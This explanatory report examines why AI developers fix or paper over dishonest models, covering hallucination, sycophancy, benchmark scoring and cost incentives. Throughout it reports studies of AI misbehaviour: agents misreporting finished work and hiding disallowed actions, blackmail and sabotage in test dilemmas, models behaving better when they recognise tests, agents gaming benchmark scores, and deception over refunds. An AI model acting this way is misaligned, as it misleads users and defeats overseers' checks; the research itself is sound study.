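# How to give AI developers reasons to fix dishonest models: disclosure, audits, publicity, liability and market pressure

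## What is a model honesty problem, and what counts as fixing it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce false or misleading statements. A model may cite a court case that never happened, praise a business plan that will lose money, or report a job as finished when half of it is missing. Faults like these are honesty problems. The companies that build the models can change the training so that a model produces fewer such statements, or they can leave the model unchanged and put warnings, filters and instructions around it. Regulators, courts, auditors, customers, insurers and journalists all have some influence over that choice, but to use it well they need to recognise a real fix, which is difficult.

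### How training leads to false statements

A developer, the company that trains a model, builds it in stages. In the first stage, the model receives a vast amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word. After each round, the training program compares the predictions with the actual words and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the scores of the actual words. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but what it writes may still be false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) points out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, imitated common human misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

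In post-training, the next stage, people or other models standing in for them rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate. This process turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, but it also makes raters' approval the target of training, and raters approve of things besides truth. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that traces flattery by models to this gap between approval and truth. Scoring can similarly encourage guessing when it penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank one.

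### Hallucination, sycophancy and deception

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. An invented court case is a typical example. Its parties and citation look believable, and the model describes it in the same tone as a real case.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users when the facts do not warrant it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that it differs in structure from hallucination, though some researchers have treated it as a kind of hallucination. A hallucination is a failure to get information right, whereas a sycophantic answer is skewed towards pleasing the user and may contain no factual error, as when a chatbot lists only the strengths of a weak essay.

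This makes sycophancy difficult to measure. A review by Batzner and colleagues found five methods in use. Some researchers ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. Others attach a short biography to the question and check whether the answer changes to suit that person. Others put misleading terms in the question, pair a picture with a false description of it, or have a second model judge the answers. None of the studies in the review asked people how sycophantic the answers seemed. So a developer that announces a fall in sycophancy has shown a fall on one of these measures, and the others may not have changed.

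*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a measure of sycophancy based on human judgement. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. Their ratings yielded an eight-item scale with three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Researchers can use it on conversations that have no answer key, such as those about a failing marriage or a moral dilemma. Participants' ratings of sycophancy were also consistently linked with their ratings of empathy, which complicates efforts to train flattery away.

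Deception is model behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs in the service of some goal. The goal need not be conscious; it can be a high score from a reviewer. Evans and colleagues similarly define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They deliberately leave out belief and intention because the harm does not depend on either.

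Some of the clearest recent examples come from agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes agents whose write-ups falsely convince a reviewing model that they have accomplished something, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other systems. Lindsey works at Anthropic, Claude's developer, on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

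### Honesty and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A model is honest if it says what its best information supports and doesn't try to create false beliefs. A model can be honest without being accurate, and vice versa.

Suppose a model's training text ends in March, a town elects a new mayor in May, and a user asks in June who the mayor is. A model that names the old mayor and mentions the date of its information is wrong but honest. Now suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a vacuum cleaner is reliable. The chatbot has access to repair records showing that most of the motors fail within a year, but it replies that nine buyers in ten gave the machine five stars in their first week. The figure is correct, but it leaves the customer with the false belief that the machine is reliable.

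Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is another way honesty and accuracy can differ. A model that abstains on every question never misleads anyone, but its accuracy is zero. Scoring models on honesty alone will therefore give top marks to a useless model.

Evans and colleagues draw a related distinction, between honesty and truthfulness, and state it formally:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
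- A system is honest if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, for every statement S, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest model says what it believes, so honesty guarantees truthfulness only if the model's beliefs are true. Evans and colleagues recommend that outside standards aim for truthfulness instead, partly because it is easier to check. An evaluator can compare a statement with the world, but comparing it with a model's beliefs requires some way of finding out what those beliefs are, and a developer with something to hide could build a model that resists the attempt. Evans and colleagues also identify a loophole in honesty standards, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a model both for making a false claim and for never contradicting its own beliefs, the model can earn both rewards by believing the claim.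 Companies already do something similar when a spokesperson sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false, in which case the company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson has not.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods: statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An outsider could enforce that standard without examining a model's internals. The authors accept that the vacuum-cleaner answer would pass. They also want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but consider that wider goal too vague to write into a standard for now. That seems the right choice for a rule with penalties, but it leaves selective truth and most flattery uncovered, and a user cannot catch those faults by looking up a fact.

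### Covering a fault and removing it

A surface mitigation hides, warns of or blocks a fault without reducing the model's tendency to produce it. An underlying fix changes the model to reduce that tendency, including in situations nobody tested.

In the case of the invented court cases, the developer can print a disclaimer under the chat window telling users to verify citations. It can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, forbidding citations that the model cannot support. It can run an output filter that looks up each citation in a legal database and deletes any that are missing. Or it can use a consistency check, which puts the same question to the model five times and withholds the answer if the name of the case keeps changing. The model still makes up cases after any of these measures. Changing the training would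 target the habit itself. Raters would mark invented citations down heavily and give credit for "I don't know of a case on this point", across enough subjects that the restraint carries over to questions nobody rated. For sycophancy, the developer can likewise demand blunt criticism in the system prompt or change the ratings so that praise for poor work loses points.

Not everyone can choose between these. A deployer, the company that puts a model into a product or service, is often a different company from the developer. It usually controls the system prompt, filters and disclaimers but has little or no say over training. For example, a law firm that rents a model can check its citations but cannot stop it from making them up.

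Even a change to a model's training can be cosmetic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested methods of "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though the model's test scores fell as they would have after real forgetting.

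The distinction also blurs in the other direction, because an instruction can become part of a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude extra instructions, including one to be deeply opposed to deception, and collected its answers. They then deleted the instructions and trained a model on the answers alone. This training changed how the model behaved without the instructions, whereas in a system prompt they would have been a surface mitigation that ended when somebody removed them.

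Surface mitigations are often sensible. A developer can ship a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, so users are exposed to the fault for less time. Where an error could kill someone, a filter makes sense even on a well-trained model, because no training removes every mistake. Some faults also have no known underlying fix yet. A mitigation becomes a problem when it makes the fault harder to see and everyone stops looking into it.

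### Three tests of an underlying fix

A fix to the underlying problem should hold in situations unlike the training cases. A developer that has trained a model not to invent court cases can test this by asking it for medical studies or quotations from minor novelists. Small changes to a test are sometimes revealing too. When Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through a fictional scenario about sabotaging research, it behaved markedly worse if the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct evidently depended on the name.

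The improvement should also remain when the developer's added instructions and filters are removed. Anyone who controls the system can easily test this, but others often cannot. An outsider with black-box access can question a model and read its answers but cannot see its internals or training, and may not be able to tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter.

The improvement should also show up in audits that the developer did not design. An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices, using information the public does not have. Independent design matters because a developer can train towards the tests it has, even without meaning to cheat. Developers report their results in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, limits and known faults. A good score there may mean that the model is better, or only that it was trained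 towards those tests.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to tell whether an honesty problem has been fixed. Neel Nanda and colleagues discuss an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on one set of tests. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8%, so the perfect score was partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

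### What changed training has achieved

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic provide the most detailed public evidence on what separates a narrow fix from a broad one. They studied fictional dilemmas in which a model, acting as an agent, has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The tests measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime, rather than honesty in the everyday sense. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

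The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then used the instructions that they later deleted to produce a version of the data in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Training on this version lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data of that kind lowered it to about 1%.

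They also tried data that was less like the test. In this "difficult advice" data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour rate |
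|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas; the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas; the assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests alone, the last two rows look like equally good fixes. Kutasov and colleagues then ran the models through a separate automated assessment that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result of those compared. Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training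 it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score partly reflected evaluation awareness.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it weakens the developer's ability to detect misbehaviour while doing little to reduce misbehaviour in general. This matters when developers are rewarded for test results, because a developer under pressure to improve one published score can train on the test and end up knowing less about its own model than before.

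The quality of the broader training mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to bring it closer to the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training at all. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training on rewards, which might have erased it.

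Measured against the three tests, this is a good result with gaps. The advice training held up in situations unlike its own cases, without added instructions. But Anthropic ran the wider assessment itself, so no outsider has confirmed the improvement. The experiments also used Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, both now well behind the frontier, and extending the lesson from blackmail to hallucination or flattery is an inference. One finding does concern hallucination directly. Models that learned the constitution's contents from documents did better on tests of recall and hallucination than models that learned the same material from question-and-answer chats. The researchers suspect that chats about unfamiliar facts can teach a model that assistants make things up.

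OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result from a similar idea, in which a model reads documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before post-training. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model that had read about good AIs scored about the same as the one that had read about bad AIs. Any effects appeared in settings close to the documents and tended to vanish after post-training on reasoning. The documents and models differed from Anthropic's, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that success depends on details nobody fully understands, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may not produce the same results at other companies.

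Lindsey, writing seven months later at the same company, is less optimistic. Lindsey says that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalizes poorly, and that work on Claude's character has often changed its behavior only in a narrow range of settings. Checking is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read.

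Developers can therefore fix the underlying causes of some faults, but not yet reliably. No company knows how to fix them all, even if a regulator or customer demands it. Regulators and customers can reasonably ask a developer what it changed in training and how the model behaves on tests that were not used in making that change.

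## Why don't developers fix these problems on their own?

A developer can lose business when its model misleads people. For example, a lawyer caught citing a case the model invented may cancel the subscription and tell colleagues. But these losses are too small to make developers fix the faults without outside pressure, because users often like flattering answers and often can't check other answers, and some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Fixing the underlying fault also costs more than adding a warning or a filter.

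### Users like flattering answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models side with the user. They put personal questions to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini since replaced by newer ones. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

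The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings.

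| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel; tone of reply varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel; reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chats come closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling right and half a point for willingness to repair. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that tracks ratings and repeat visits would conclude that the flattering model is the better product.

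Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants, in an October 2025 preprint, and the journal version added the one on labels. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A cooler, more machine-like tone didn't weaken the effect either. So a developer that responds to complaints about flattery by adding a label or changing the tone would leave most of the harm in place.

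The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so they compare endorsement with criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, where 1,099 people discussed a conflict in a single conversation. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's side. The two teams measured different outcomes, but some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may come from criticism making people more contrite.

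People still preferred flattery in the fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

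Developers use people's ratings in training, so raters' preference for agreeable answers can end up in the model. OpenAI, for example, partly blamed thumbs-up ratings for a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that models have become more honest in spite of user feedback. Rating data give that view only limited support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three public collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest where the user was right, so agreement was warranted.

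The collections differed most on mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, where agreement would do harm. On these, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore partly control how much its training rewards flattery by choosing its raters and the instructions it gives them.

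The same team tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or doubt. The models wrongly went along with the user in anywhere from 0.18% to 47.88% of their answers. These developers compete for many of the same users, so market pressure evidently doesn't force all of them to build models that flatter. That pressure may grow, though, as chatbots remember more about people. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user just before the question, all 14 models wrongly agreed more often, by an average of 7 percentage points.

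Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users had detected the flattery by pitching deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be somebody else, or asking a rival chatbot the same question. Some then moved to a competitor, and others stopped confiding in chatbots altogether.

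Departures like these would give a developer a reason to change its training, but Noshin and colleagues could not say how common they are, and people who post on such a forum are not typical users. In a rough keyword count, 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feeling and 9.96% expressed positive feeling. Some of the positive posts came from people who valued the reassurance during illness or after trauma. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that tell the chatbot to be more critical. Users who write such instructions build a surface mitigation at no cost to the developer and remain customers.

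### Users often cannot check the answers

Most people ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes a false answer hard to spot. Flattery can be just as hard to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices solve problems with the help of chatbots. When participants relied on a highly sycophantic chatbot, they were more likely to make unhelpful changes to their code, yet 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy.

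Some harm also builds up too slowly for anyone to trace it to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Few people would notice a change that small, so few would complain to the company.

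Users' checking habits can give a company an incentive to make its AI flatter them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that gains nothing directly from its AI agreeing with users. The company advertises a very reliable AI, but the AI is less reliable than advertised on the user's topic. The user doesn't know this, and she judges whether the AI is as good as advertised from its answer and any check she makes. The company chooses in advance how the AI will turn evidence into answers, and it wants those answers to look as though they came from the advertised product.

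An honest AI in this setup starts from what the user already believes and moves towards the new evidence:

honest answer = prior belief + β × (evidence − prior belief)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more reliable AI. Suppose a homeowner expects a renovation to cost $50,000 and the evidence points to $60,000. With the values from Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the advertised AI has a β of 0.97 and would answer $59,700. The actual AI has a β of 0.3, so its honest answer is $53,000. A more reliable AI gives answers further from what the user expected, so a less reliable one has to exaggerate to appear reliable.

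If the homeowner never checks, the company does best by multiplying every departure from her belief by the square root of 0.97/0.3, or about 1.8, so she hears $55,400. Checking reduces the exaggeration because it reveals how far the answer was from the truth. If she checks every answer, the factor falls to about 1.06 and she hears roughly $53,200. That is still not an honest answer, which would have a factor of 1.

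Now suppose the homeowner checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Any check hurts the weaker AI on average, even when it is honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore gains by moving the AI's answers towards what she already believes, which makes checks less likely, and she is likely to hear a figure below $53,000. In the paper's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to one in four for a very surprising one. The company then does best by making the AI sycophantic for about 85% of its assessments and having it exaggerate the rest.

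Cheng and Reshidi conclude that this incentive would remain even if training stopped rewarding agreement, and that checking every answer equally would only replace flattery with exaggeration. In their model, sycophancy fades as the AI's real reliability on a topic approaches what the company advertises. A company could presumably close that gap by improving the AI or by advertising less. This is a theory with no measurements of real companies, and it assumes a company knows how reliable its AI is on each topic and tunes the answers accordingly. Unlike a simple taste for flattery, it offers an explanation for why sycophancy varies between subjects.

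### Some of the harm falls on other people

Cheng and colleagues studied people who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot and then wrote a letter to the other party. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The other party had no say in which chatbot the participant used. Someone who never receives an apology can't respond by cancelling a subscription, and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on someone outside the transaction, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to avoid it.

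A buyer that deploys the model to its own customers may even profit when the model misleads them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test for such cases. To distinguish lying from ignorance, the researchers first ask a neutral question to confirm that the model knows what a customer is entitled to, such as a refund. They then give the model a reason to deny the entitlement and record whether it makes false claims.

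Rates of deception varied substantially among the 18 models tested and from one subject to another. Honesty training reduced the deception, so at least a partial fix exists. But the fix benefits the customer who gets the refund, while the deployer, which pays the developer, has to pay for it.

### Real fixes cost more than surface ones

Adding a sentence to a system prompt takes minutes. An underlying fix requires researchers to find a training method that works, computing time to run it, and tests to confirm that the improvement carries over to new situations. The advice dataset that worked so well for Anthropic was small, but the researchers had to compare it with several less effective alternatives. Retraining can also damage a model's other abilities or delay a release, and removing flattery may reduce revenue if users enjoyed it.

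A simple rule shows how these costs interact with outside pressure. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it treats the developer as caring only about money. The developer prefers the underlying fix when

P × (q_surface − q_fix) > extra cost of the fix

Here P is the penalty for each percentage point of detected faults, which can be a fine, lost sales, a higher insurance premium or the cost of bad publicity. The two q terms are the fault rates that an outside tool, such as a benchmark or an audit, detects, one after a surface mitigation and the other after an underlying fix.

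Suppose the fix costs $9 million more than the surface mitigation, and the penalty P is $2 million for each percentage point of answers with detected faults. One tool detects faults in 8% of answers after the surface mitigation and 2% after the fix. The fix then saves 2 × 6 = $12 million in penalties, more than its extra cost, so the developer chooses it. A weaker tool detects faults in 2.5% of answers after the surface mitigation and 2% after the fix. With that tool, the fix saves only 2 × 0.5 = $1 million, so the developer chooses the surface mitigation. To change that decision, P would have to exceed $18 million, nine times its original value.

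The developer and its models are identical in both cases, so how well a tool detects dishonesty matters as much as how severe the penalty is. The weaker tool might be a set of well-known questions that the developer's filter already catches, and the stronger one might be an audit done with the filter switched off.

Because users can't check answers, the detected difference stays small. It can even be negative, for instance if a benchmark counts "I don't know" as a fault and so gives the more honest model the worse score. Harm to third parties adds nothing to P until a court or regulator makes the developer pay for it.

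### What happens when fixes become cheaper

AI may soon lower the cost of fixing these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents saw each other's scores before trying again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

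For each of the ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about, though by varying amounts. On sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On deception, the average score in a simulated conversation audit, where 10 is worst, fell from 7.5 to about 5.7. The methods reduced these faults, but users would still encounter them.

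Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150. Five agents working for the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing time for training and scoring. The agents' best methods outscored the best human proposals on all seven faults that the humans attempted, though the humans had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

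The models also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the tests were too small to reliably detect a loss of ability of less than about 11 to 13 points. The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

One trial came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Other tests might show a wider gap, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit.

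Suppose automation cuts the extra cost of the fix in the rule from $9 million to $900,000. With the weaker tool, the fix saves the developer only $1 million in penalties, but that is now just enough to justify making it. Cheaper fixes can make up for mediocre detection, and a regulator or buyer could get a real improvement with a smaller penalty.

But automation also makes it easier to train a model to pass a test without fixing the fault it measures. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same fault, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for jailbreaks,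 which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but the average improvement on the others was almost zero.

When a developer faces one well-known test, this kind of training works very well as a surface mitigation because it lowers q_surface to about the level of q_fix. The underlying fix then saves nothing in penalties, so the developer has no financial reason to choose it if it costs even slightly more. As fixes get cheaper, outsiders will need tests that developers haven't seen, and more than one for each fault.

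Chen and colleagues caught agents gaming their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

Cheap research may also contain honest mistakes that nobody catches. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no clear way to check whether an answer is right, so automated work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Fixes for the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study were easier to check because each fault already had public benchmarks. Without such benchmarks, a developer could pay to fix the underlying problem, sincerely report that the fix had worked,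 and release a model that still misleads people.

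## Does changing how benchmarks score wrong answers change what developers build?

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and usually publish the scores at launch. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model that admits ignorance can score lower than one that bluffs. Evaluators can change the marking without a new law or developers' agreement. A new marking scheme changes which model comes top, but it is harder to establish whether it changes how developers train their models. The evidence so far is one experiment and about a year of public scores.

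### Why next-word training produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

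The paper, which *Nature* published online in April 2026, shows that next-word training would produce some answers like these even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model learns spelling and grammar well because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The model has learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies one even for a person it has never read about, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

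How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model, and it would get nearly all of them wrong. Apart from some small correction terms, this gives

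hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

To prove this, Kalai and colleagues use the model to classify statements as true or false, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model's probabilities can't depend on the real date, so the date might as well have been drawn at random after training ended. The model then classifies dates no better than a coin toss would, and a model that can't recognise a wrong date will also write wrong dates. In general, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of classification errors.

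The result fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear very often in training text. It explains invented book references less well, because most publications also appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The result also applies only to a model straight after next-word training, when its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Post-training can teach the model to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in that text. Hallucination in a finished product is therefore avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists partly because benchmarks give lower scores to models that avoid it.

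### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's marking instructions could lead a grader to give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and an answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

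Two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. Since o4-mini has the higher accuracy, the decision rule from the previous section gives a developer judged on accuracy a financial reason to prefer it, even though most people would rather consult GPT-5-mini.

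Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know how developers use benchmark scores. They write that developers in effect optimise for scores throughout development, including when choosing data and algorithms, but they don't trace any particular training decision to a benchmark.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

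p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues use t for the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, t is 3/4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If it is 80% sure, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and if it is 70% sure, answering loses 0.2 points on average. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error.

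Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, a format they call an open rubric. How cautious a model should be depends on the use. A made-up acronym does little damage, while a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the evaluator keeps the penalty secret, the model has no basis for adjusting its caution, and an overconfident or timid model may score highest because its usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty.

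With an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question, a developer can also train a model to abstain when unsure without giving up a high accuracy score. Evaluators who want plain accuracy tell the model that errors carry no penalty and that it should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini is more cautious than o4-mini, but with that instruction on SimpleQA it abstained on only 1.5% of questions and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

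Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this format. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence when a dozen better-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

### An experiment with four models

In February 2026 the researchers put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored each model with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice, then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. The program keeps the first answer if they do and otherwise returns "I don't know".

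The table gives the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the check.

| Model | No penalty, marking not stated | Penalty of 1, marking not stated | No penalty, marking stated | Penalty of 1, marking stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
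| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

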